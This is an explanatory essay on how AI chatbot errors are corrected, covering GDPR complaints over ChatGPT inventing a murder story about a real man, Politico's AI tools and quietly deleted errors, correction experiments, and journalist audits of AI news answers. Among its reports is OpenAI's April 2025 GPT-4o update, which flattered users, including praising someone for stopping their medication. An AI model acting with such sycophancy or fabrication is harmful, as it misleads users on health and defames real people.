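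A complainant in Poland had a similar experience. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI first blocked prompts that mentioned him, which he had not asked for, and later told him it couldn't correct the errors. He suggested a filter that would compare ChatGPT's output with a database of corrected facts. This would be closer to a newspaper correction than blocking, because the next person to ask would get the right date instead of no answer.

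OpenAI has since built a tool that can block individual details about a public figure and leave the rest available. The company told the Canadian regulators that when someone asks for a correction, it first verifies that the information concerns that person and that the model produced the error. It then decides case by case what to do, and puts the person's details on a blocklist if it can't correct them. The regulators accepted this as pragmatic but saw a gap, because OpenAI often can't confirm which person a piece of information refers to. Someone with a common name may therefore get no correction.

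A more direct approach is knowledge editing, which changes some of a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer about one fact and otherwise behaves as before. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that the usual test of this method was too easy. It kept supplying the correct words so far as the model produced its answer, so one wrong word could not lead to another. When edited models had to answer on their own, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. Performance collapsed after 1,000 edits in a row. A company that made corrections as often as the Associated Press did in early 2018 would pass that number in about seven months.

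A successful edit can still leave the model inconsistent. If a developer changed the birth date a model gives for Schrems, the model might still give his age based on the old one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods often failed to update facts that followed from the one they had changed. Holmen's case is harder because there is no correct criminal record to replace the false one. The right answer was that the model had no information about him.

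OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model, so that it no longer uses or generates particular personal information, is not currently feasible, because the model stores no copy of a fact that someone could delete. Instead, the company filters a person's verified details out of future training runs. A newer tool also masks names, telephone numbers and other personal information in web pages before training.

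Retraining takes time, and people keep using the old model until a new one replaces it. The filter can remove a false rumour from the training text, but it can't remove a story that nobody had written. A model trained on no text about Holmen might still invent a biography for him unless its developers also train it to respond that it has no information. An invention can also become training text. noyb points out that ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training by default, and Holmen's own conversation contained the murder story.

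None of these repairs reaches someone who has already read the false answer. That person has only a standing warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The Canadian regulators found it in small grey type under the box where users write, not beside the answer. The warning appears with both true and false answers, so it would not count as a correction under the Associated Press's rules. Asking again may not help. When the regulators' testers questioned a false statement that an academic had worked on a certain research project, ChatGPT confidently repeated it. Those tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has retired.

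### The European complaints are still open

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have false data corrected. Both of noyb's complaints rely on the accuracy rule. The group argues that a warning doesn't remove the obligation, and that hiding a false statement from users isn't enough if the model still contains it.

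noyb's latest records show no decision on either complaint. The one about Schrems's date of birth began in Austria in April 2024. The Austrian authority tried to settle it, then concluded that it could not decide the case alone, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaints unit in January 2025. Late that year, noyb still listed it as pending in its case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Holmen's complaint began in Norway in March 2025 and also went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, with the last entry from June 2025.

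Italy's regulator moved faster, fining OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024 for violations that included failing to report a data breach and training without a legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final action of its kind that any European regulator had taken. According to PPC Land, a news site that covers marketing and privacy law, the court ruled only that Italy had lost the right to decide the case once Ireland recognised OpenAI's Irish company in February 2024. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The regulator could still appeal.

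Jansen asked in October 2026 whether a hallucinated statement about a real person is personal data at all, and suggested that the answer depends on whether it looks factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would probably qualify as personal data under that test, since it gave his full name and true details of his family. If regulators decided that most hallucinations are not personal data, the right to correction would not apply to them, however harmful they were.

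In May 2026, Canada's federal regulator and two of the provincial regulators found that OpenAI had not met accuracy requirements with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal regulator treated the matter as conditionally resolved because of the company's later changes, including the search feature and new factual tests. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised further steps. The published commitments do not include telling users about false answers they have already received.

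European law might require that. Article 19 of the GDPR obliges a company that corrects personal data to inform each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The rule closely resembles the Associated Press's request to subscribers, except that it is law. A user who asked about Holmen and read the murder story looks very much like a recipient. So far the argument has been about whether OpenAI must correct the data at all.

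### Finding the people who read it

The Associated Press knows which organisations subscribe, and it sent them all the same sentence about Volovodyuk, so it can send them all the same correction. It doesn't know who read the story on the *Seattle Times* website. An AI company, by contrast, may be able to see from its logs which accounts asked about Holmen and exactly what the assistant answered. But one person might have read that he was a murderer, another that he was a footballer, and a third that the assistant had no information about him, so the company has to check each answer before deciding whether to send a correction and what it should say.

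Errors are harder to find when they are worded differently. Suppose an assistant has been telling people that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1935. One answer gives the year, another gives the bridge's age as 94, and a third places the opening a year before Hitler took power. A search for "1932" finds only the first. A language model could search by meaning instead, but at a large scale even a good one would wrongly flag many answers.

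If 300 of 10 million stored conversations contained the error, a model that found 95% of the errors but wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations would lead the company to notify 285 of the people affected and about 100,000 others. If the company first searched for the bridge's name and found 2,000 conversations, including all 300 with the error, the same model would lead it to notify the same 285 people and only 17 others. Notification is therefore most practical for errors about a named person, place or product, which are also the ones most likely to harm someone in particular.

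AI companies won't be able to reach some users. People can use ChatGPT on the web without signing in, so OpenAI has no account through which to contact them. Others delete their conversations. Companies that build chatbots on someone else's model may keep the only usable records of what those chatbots told people. The model's developer could ask these companies to pass on a correction, but it would have no more power to make them do it than the Associated Press has over its subscribers.

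### Privacy and cost

To notify users who saw an error, a company must keep their conversations and search them. Many users would object to that more than to a wrong date. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of paid reviewers and notes a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting the data must tell users. Canadian regulators had earlier found that many people were probably unaware that staff might review their chats. A software search exposes less than a human reader does, but the company must still keep a record that some users would rather it destroyed.

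Correction notices can reveal private information. If a company emails a user about a corrected answer on HIV medication, anyone who shares the inbox could learn what the user had asked. It is safer to put the correction next to the wrong answer in the original conversation. Like the agency's note at the bottom of a story, though, it reaches only those who return, and people seldom reopen old chats. For a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, the company could message the user that a correction is waiting, without giving any details.

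A notice can also harm the person it is meant to help. The company can't tell a stranger that Holmen did not murder his children without mentioning the accusation, perhaps to someone who had forgotten it. The Online News Association cites Craigslist founder Craig Newmark's advice that a correction should have at least as much effect as the error without reinforcing it. A notice could read, "An earlier answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was false. He has no criminal conviction of the kind it described." The company should also ask him first, because he may not want anyone to hear about it again.

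Sending the messages would cost little. If a company corrected 149 errors a month and each had reached 2,000 people, it would send about 300,000 notices a month, a normal volume for a large online service. Most of the expense would come from checking the corrections. A politician who really had been convicted of a crime might ask the company to tell thousands of users that the report was false, and if the company agreed, it would be spreading a new error as a correction. Someone would need to confirm each disputed fact with an independent source, as a reporter should before publishing a story.

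Poynter's partial embed suggests a way to reduce the conflict with privacy. The company could publish a list of corrections, and the app on a user's phone could compare it with conversations stored there and show any correction that matched, without telling the company. Both the conversations and the software for matching meanings would have to be on the phone, so this would suit some products better than others. People whom no notice can reach could also check the published list, much as readers of the *New York Times* have been able to find its corrections in one place since 1972.

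A company should not notify everyone about every error, even if doing so were free, because users who received a notice every time an answer misdated a bridge would soon ignore all notices. It should tell people when an answer contained a false accusation against someone, or when it could lead them to harm their health, lose money or miss a legal deadline. For an error like the misdated bridge, correcting later answers and adding an entry to the public list is enough.

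## Politico's AI summaries and errors removed without a correction

The union that represents journalists at Politico, an American political news organisation, accused management of deleting errors from AI-written summaries on the homepage without acknowledging them. The Associated Press would have required a notice using the word "correction".

### Summaries at the top of the homepage

In August 2024, Politico's homepage began showing AI-written "Live Summaries" of news from the Democratic National Convention. The feature appeared again that October for the vice-presidential debate. The technology journalist Brian Merchant reported that staff learned of the launch an hour beforehand, according to Landymore's *Politico’s Owner Is Embarrassing Its Journalists With Garbled AI Slop*.

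The summaries contained invented quotations and misspelled names, and some used phrases that Politico's stylebook rules out, such as "criminal migrants". An invented quotation needs a correction because readers may go on believing that a politician said it. Editors can usually replace a phrase without a notice if it only breaks house style, but "criminal migrants" is a borderline case because it could suggest that the people described had committed crimes.

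According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025), one summary also misattributed political actions, and Politico "quietly removed" the errors instead of following its usual correction procedure. NewsGuild is an American journalists' union, unrelated to the ratings company NewsGuard, and the PEN Guild is its unit at Politico and a sister publication, E&E News.

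### Lobbyists who did not exist

In March 2025 Politico launched Report-Builder, a tool made with the company Capitol AI. Subscribers to Politico's expensive professional service could ask about a policy and get a report of about 500 words based on Politico's archive, with a headline and citations to its journalists' articles. No editor read the reports before subscribers received them.

Staff asked the tool what two fictional groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. Tani (2025) reproduces the answer in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*. In it, the basket weavers are worried about data privacy and the plumbers support a bill to make tips tax-deductible. The tips bill was real, which made the answer more plausible, and the passage on privacy ended with a footnote. A Wikipedia editor who opened the cited article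 would presumably have found no mention of the basket weavers.

Few paying subscribers would ask a trick question about an invented group, but errors also came up on ordinary subjects. One report referred to "the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", although the Supreme Court had overturned that abortion ruling in 2022 and Politico had broken the news in advance. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the PEN Guild, told Merchant that a report on President Biden's oil policies listed only Trump's. Politico's product team fixed the Roe error, Tani reports, but there is no sign that it alerted subscribers who already had a faulty report.

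### What the arbitrator decided

The journalists' first union contract, ratified in 2024, requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

The union filed grievances and then took the dispute to an arbitrator, who heard the case in July 2025 and ruled on 26 November. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the grievances over both products to August 2024, but that can't be right for Report-Builder, which launched seven months later.

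NewsGuild announced the result on 1 December in *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The trade press took the findings largely from the union, as Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, makes clear. A few of the arbitrator's own phrases are also public, including one in Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. Since the union was a party to the case, it is worth keeping its words apart from his:

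| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| AI "as used in these instances" cannot yet rival human accuracy and reliability | The arbitrator, in a quotation |
| Report-Builder's output included "erroneous and even absurd" material | The arbitrator, in a quotation |
| Politico gave no proper notice and did not bargain over either tool | The union, summarising the ruling |
| Live Summaries ran without human editing, contained factual errors and "were not corrected" | The union, summarising the ruling |
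| Politico removed the errors quietly | The union, before the hearing |

The last two rows are consistent if Politico deleted the errors and published no correction. But the union's summary of the ruling covers only the missing correction. The evidence that Politico quietly removed the errors is weaker, consisting of the union's allegation and Merchant's reporting, for which he interviewed Wittenberg.

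Accounts of the editing also differ a little. MediaPost's *AI Fail*, which draws on a Nieman Lab report about the hearing transcript, says the summary tool was under editorial control but worked so fast that editors could barely keep up. For readers, this is much the same as no editing, because they can read a sentence before an editor has checked it.

The ruling is narrower than the union's celebrations suggest. It concerned a breach of contract involving two tools that ran without adequate oversight, not a general duty to readers. The arbitrator also qualified the judgment with the word "yet", which suggests it could change.

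Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision. In their statement, which Ponsford prints in full, they mentioned "some AI-powered products" but no errors. In May 2026, after months of talks, management agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries. NewsGuild's announcement of the agreement doesn't mention any notice to readers or subscribers. The remedy went to the union's members, which isn't surprising because they are the people a union contract protects.

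### Was the report tool outside the newsroom?

Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified for management. He conceded that he wouldn't publish some of the faulty reports as articles, because the information in them "does not reflect reality". But according to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), he argued that newsroom standards did not apply to Report-Builder because it sat "outside the newsroom". Product and engineering teams had built it, and editorial staff did not review its output.

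Part of this argument is circular. If the rule requires human oversight, the absence of oversight can't be the reason the rule doesn't apply. If the standard depended on who wrote the text, a publisher could also escape it by moving any unreliable product to another department.

Still, Schatz has a point that a news organisation publishes plenty of material its editors don't vouch for. Readers can reasonably expect editors to check the claims in an article, but not those in an advertisement or a reader's comment, and publishers label advertisements so that readers won't mistake them for news.

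Live Summaries clearly count as news by this test, because they described a major political event near the top of a news site's homepage as it happened. Report-Builder is a harder case. Tani reports that the tool carried an emphatic notice to users that it was a beta, or trial version, and management compared it to a search engine. But a search engine mainly points to existing pages, and a search for an invented guild should find nothing relevant. Report-Builder wrote new sentences and cited Politico's reporters for them. Subscribers who pay a premium for that reporting would reasonably read those sentences as a summary of it. A beta label might prepare them for a missing article or an awkward layout, but it would hardly prepare them for a summary that attributed Trump's policies to Biden.

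The publisher should therefore have to meet the standard whenever readers expect it to, regardless of which department or program produced the text. The contract partly supports this, because the clause on ethical standards that MediaPost quotes covers AI that "Politico or its employees" use, which includes more than the newsroom.

The clause has a different gap, because it applies only to "newsgathering". Management argued that the live summaries were not newsgathering, according to TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025), a syndicated article that is weaker evidence than the other accounts. In ordinary English, summarising a speech is closer to writing than to gathering news, though the clause defines newsgathering to include the "organization" of information. A rule about AI text would be harder to dispute if it covered anything an AI system writes under the publisher's name.

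Even that wording wouldn't cover every product. Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools* reports that Politico has begun testing a connection that gives some energy subscribers its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. In those tools, another company's model writes the answer. A subscriber might expect Politico to be responsible for its articles and the AI company for the summary, but only if the screen clearly shows which text is Politico's and which is the model's.

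### Reasons to delete quietly

Silent removal helps later visitors, who no longer see the false quotation. It is also quick, which matters on a live page where the next update may replace the text within minutes. The Live Summaries ran outside Politico's normal content system, according to the union's summary of the ruling, so there may have been no obvious place for a correction.

Other reasons for removing an error without a correction serve the publisher more than readers. A correction tells people who never saw the error that the publisher made one. It also leaves a permanent record that a rival, a litigant or a union with a grievance can use. Without a correction, readers who saw the invented quotation before the publisher removed it still believe it, and anyone who goes back to check can no longer show that it was there.

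### What a retraction costs the outlet

*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) measured what an outlet gains and loses when it admits an error. The researchers showed 2,862 people in the United States a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. The story was based on a real one that both the CBC and the *New York Times* had retracted.

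Participants rated how accurate the claim was and how much they trusted the CBC. They then saw a second feed, which the researchers assigned at random. It contained a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from a third party asking why anyone had published such an unreliable source, both, or neither. Afterwards they answered the same questions again, on four-point scales. The table shows the effects compared with people who saw neither message:

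| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Third party's questions | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, questions first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Among people who saw neither message, 63.3% thought the claim was very or somewhat accurate. The third party's tweet reduced that to 53.2%, and the retraction reduced it to 19.0% while doing the CBC fairly little harm.

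Nevertheless, an outlet that cared only about trust would have kept quiet. If nobody else has noticed the error, a retraction lowers trust by 0.11 points. If a critic has already raised questions, a retraction increases the loss from 0.06 to at least 0.14 points. Corrections also reduced trust most among people with the highest general trust in the media, who may well be an outlet's best customers.

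Freitag and colleagues did not test the situation the union describes at Politico, in which the publisher deleted an error and someone later exposed the deletion. Exposure could do the outlet much more damage than an honest retraction. Suppose the damage is 0.33 points, three times as much. Silent removal would still do less expected damage whenever the chance of exposure was below one in three, and for a sentence on a busy live page the chance is probably far lower. An editor who weighs each case separately will therefore often have a reason to say nothing, which is a good argument for a fixed rule, such as the Associated Press's, that takes the decision away from the person who would be embarrassed.

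The experiment used one story, and the CBC is unfamiliar to many Americans. It also measured trust within a single session, so it can't show whether correcting errors for years improves an outlet's reputation. It tested a full retraction, which is more serious than correcting a misspelled name. Freitag and colleagues note that the only earlier experiment, in Sweden, found that a minor correction about the cost of a water park did not increase readers' trust.

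### Chatbots that correct themselves

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three ways of correcting a chatbot. They recruited 120 people through Prolific, an online research service, and had each talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot. After some small talk about food and hobbies, Drew stated a common health myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't sleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, either Drew, a webpage, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the statement.

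Participants rated Drew on seven-point scales, and the researchers calculated how far belief in the myth had fallen:

| Who made the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, since the differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Drew kept more credibility by making the correction itself, which several participants took as a sign of honesty. In the Dr. Kerry group, by contrast, one person decided Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up lies.

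Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction doesn't damage a chatbot's credibility, but their design can't establish that. No group heard the myth without a correction, and participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end. Drew may have lost credibility in all three groups, but less in one. The published statistics also correspond to 102 people, not 120, and Sen and Lee don't explain the difference. If the missing people had left one group because they disliked Drew, that group's average rating would be too high.

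The researchers also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction. The correlation was 0.38 in what appears to be a group of 33 people, so the true value could be from about 0.04 to 0.64. An engineer might reasonably decide not to design a chatbot around this finding, particularly as a chatbot that is more persuasive when right may also be more persuasive when wrong.

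The CBC lost slightly more trust by retracting its story than it did from a critic's questions, while Drew did better by correcting itself. The two experiments probably differ because the critic's tweet convinced few people that the CBC's story was false, so most had little reason to trust the CBC less. In the chatbot experiment, people learned about the error to a similar extent in every group. For each point of improvement in belief, the CBC lost 0.13 points of trust after its retraction (0.11 ÷ 0.86) and 0.38 after the critic's tweet (0.06 ÷ 0.16), though the second figure is imprecise. A publisher whose readers will be convinced of the error anyway is probably better off telling them itself, but silence still protects its reputation better if they would otherwise never find out.

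Drew also had an advantage over real assistants. The researchers had scripted both the myth and the correction, so Drew never had to discover the error.

### How Google and OpenAI explained their errors

AI companies sometimes publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and why. A newsroom would ask whether it names the error, gives the right answer and reaches the people affected.

In May 2024, soon after Google began showing AI-written answers called AI Overviews above its search results in the United States, users shared screenshots of absurd ones, including a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google restricted the feature, and its head of search, Liz Reid, published an explanation on 30 May. She acknowledged the glue advice and an answer about eating rocks, and attributed both to jokes and satire on the web that the system had treated as serious. She also listed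 changes to prevent similar answers.

Google's blog post named some of the errors, whereas Politico's statement named none. The post had less need to give the right answer because most people know not to eat rocks, but a correction of a subtler medical error would need to include it. People who had seen a wrong answer would learn of the explanation only if they read the company blog or the news coverage.

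Reid also wrote that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous answers about smoking during pregnancy. Readers had no easy way to check this, because an AI Overview has no public page history. A public record of removed answers would also help a company show that it never gave the answers in fake screenshots.

OpenAI's case involved a change in behaviour rather than a single answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and published two explanations in the next few days.

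The second, on 2 May, was unusually frank about the cause. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly. Newspaper corrections rarely explain how an error got through, so in this respect OpenAI told the public more than most newsrooms do.

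It did much less for individual users. OpenAI described the fault in general terms and replaced the model, but it did not mark the faulty replies. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a drug might have received the flattering answer on a Saturday and never seen either post. If that person asked again a week later, the restored model might have advised caution without mentioning that ChatGPT had said the opposite.

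That second answer would be better, but it would silently replace the first, much like an edited sentence on a live page. When the earlier reply is still in the conversation, an assistant can do as Drew did and point to its earlier advice, state that it was wrong and explain what has changed.

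## What journalists found when they graded AI assistants

A language model did the grading in most of the citation tests described earlier. News organisations have also had journalists grade AI answers by hand, using the standards they apply to their own reporting. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published one of the largest of these studies in October 2025.

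### How 271 journalists graded the answers

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The main results come from 2,709 answers to these questions, graded by 271 journalists. The journalists also graded 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters had added.

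Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. The journalists then rated each answer on five criteria:

- Accuracy: are the facts right, and do quotations match the source?
- Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims?
- Opinion and fact: can a reader tell which is which?
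- Editorialising: does the answer add opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster?
- Context: does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer?

For each criterion, the journalists could record no issues, some issues or significant issues, or choose "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. An answer with a significant issue on any criterion counted towards the headline figure.

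### From newsroom standards to grading criteria

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published with the study, lists 38 kinds of error in seven groups, with a definition and examples of each. Fourteen of them concern sourcing.

Some newsroom standards are easy to turn into grading rules. Journalists expect the words inside quotation marks to be the speaker's own, so the toolkit defines an "altered quote" as one that only partly matches what the person said. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article it cited had "savage pay cuts". The sentence would have been fine as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks make it an error, which a grader can find by comparing the answer with the article.

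Other standards depend more on judgement. The toolkit lists "sources with inadequate editorial control" as an error, but notes that people may disagree about which sources qualify. An easy case is Gemini's use of a link to another Gemini conversation to support a statement about Greenland, which is circular sourcing. A harder case is ChatGPT's use of a Reddit discussion to explain why eastern Germans vote for the AfD, a far-right party. The discussion is reasonable evidence of what some Germans say about the subject, but poor evidence of why people voted as they did.

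The toolkit also asks for disclosure of a source's partisan ties. In NewsGuard's election audit, nearly all the answers that cited disguised partisan sites would not have met this criterion.

### What the 45% includes

Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistants' answers, and at least one issue, significant or minor, in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

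| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% |

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with a significant sourcing issue, which greatly raised the overall rate. Without Gemini, the rate would have been 18%. The four assistants had much closer rates of accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

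Gemini gave no link to a specific source in 42% of its answers, and the study counted this as a significant issue even when the answer was correct. In one answer about whether Türkiye is in the European Union, Gemini added that such a widely known fact didn't need a specific news source. The EBU treats this as overconfidence, but Wikipedia's editors probably wouldn't ask for a footnote for that fact either.

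Gemini often credited broadcasters with claims that nobody could trace to them, which is harder to defend. One answer about the Los Angeles fires repeatedly cited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led there. Evaluators found such untraceable or incorrect attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers. The EBU suspects that the prompts encouraged these attributions by opening with a request to use a broadcaster's material. Few people begin their questions that way, so ordinary users may have seen this fault less often.

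Results also depended on the question. 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did badly on facts that had recently changed. Several named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

### Did the assistants improve?

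The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in its sample with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The margin of sampling error on this 14-point drop is about 8 points either way, so the drop is unlikely to be pure chance. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the margin on that drop is about 7 points, so the true change could be zero.

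The two rounds also differed in ways that could bias the comparison. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which might hide some improvement. On the other hand, the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

The companies have since replaced the models. OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's free users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before publication. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026.

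In a smaller, more recent British project, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere. Repeating the questions also showed that some chatbots changed their answers, which a single round can easily miss.

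### The graders' own interest

The EBU's graders work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience. The report warns that assistants may be diverting readers from news sites, asks regulators to act, and demands more control over how AI companies use broadcasters' content. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 participants, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A high error rate would strengthen both the report's case and the lawsuit.

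Several parts of the method limit this bias. The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer, and the organisers did not choose questions to trip up the assistants. Every broadcaster received the same definitions, with examples of minor and significant issues. Project teams then checked whether each significant issue had clear evidence and was classified correctly. This would mostly have removed grades that were too harsh, because the teams reviewed the faults journalists had reported rather than looking for missed ones.

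The safeguards still leave room for bias. The teams that checked the grades worked for the same broadcasters, and everyone knew that an AI had written all the answers. The methodology does not mention two journalists grading the same answer independently, so readers can't tell how often they would have agreed.

Broadcasters may also judge errors about themselves more severely than readers would. Gemini attributed an economist's praise of the chipmaker Nvidia to VRT, the Belgian broadcaster that had quoted him. VRT has good reason to object because the error makes it look biased, but the reader still learned something the economist had actually said.

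### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard published a narrower test of whether chatbots challenge false stories that foreign governments spread. The 30 questions covered 15 stories, with one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

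NPR checked whether each answer began by rejecting the false claim, accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a "debunk", one that did none was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

One answer from Meta AI shows why a middle category was useful. It named the magazine *Le Point* as the source of a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, but the magazine had never published the story. The caveat that no official confirmation could be found appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

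For search engines, NPR recorded a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is generous to search engines, because one sound link is enough to pass and the user still has to pick it. Even so, search pages failed more often than chatbots failed to challenge the stories, so chatbots probably had a real advantage on these questions. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the ordinary links, though Google's summaries debunked most of the stories while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

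Google objected that such queries are rare and that some of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Google is right that the results don't measure the error rate for ordinary news questions. NPR also checked only the main point of each answer, so an answer that correctly rejected a false story could pass even if it got a date wrong.

### Voting questions before the midterms

Voting procedures are difficult for assistants because the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. Several organisations tested assistants on these rules before the American midterm elections of November 2026.

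Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reported in September on another study, which found that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

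In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of the *Washington Post* tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot. Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR story about a study by the Dewey Square Group. The study covered seven AI products, including two of Google's search features, and found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT about one in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

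The States United Democracy Center (2026), a non-profit that works with state officials, examined nearly 1,000 answers about six states. According to the news site CyberScoop, follow-up tests in three of those states found no errors from either model tested. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share |
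|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| *Washington Post* | No congressional district named | 48% |
| Study reported by Nix | Incomplete or outdated answer | Nearly a third |
| Dewey Square Group | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
| Dewey Square Group | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| States United, follow-up | Error | 0% |
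| States United | Incomplete list of candidates for governor | 88.9% |

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The range from 0% to 90% is weak evidence of how much the assistants differ or improved over the year. Forum AI's figures of 36% and 90%, for example, describe the same set of answers. An incomplete list of candidates may contain no false statement, so the States United researchers could find no errors and still judge most lists inadequate. A voter would care about both errors and omissions, because leaving a candidate off the list could affect a vote as much as misspelling every name on it.

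Error rates also depend on whether claims or whole answers are counted. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries unsupported by the cited sources. If an answer makes five claims, each with an independent one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%. The EBU's headline figure happens to be the same, but the EBU graded whole answers on five criteria, while the Washington University research checked individual claims for a single fault.

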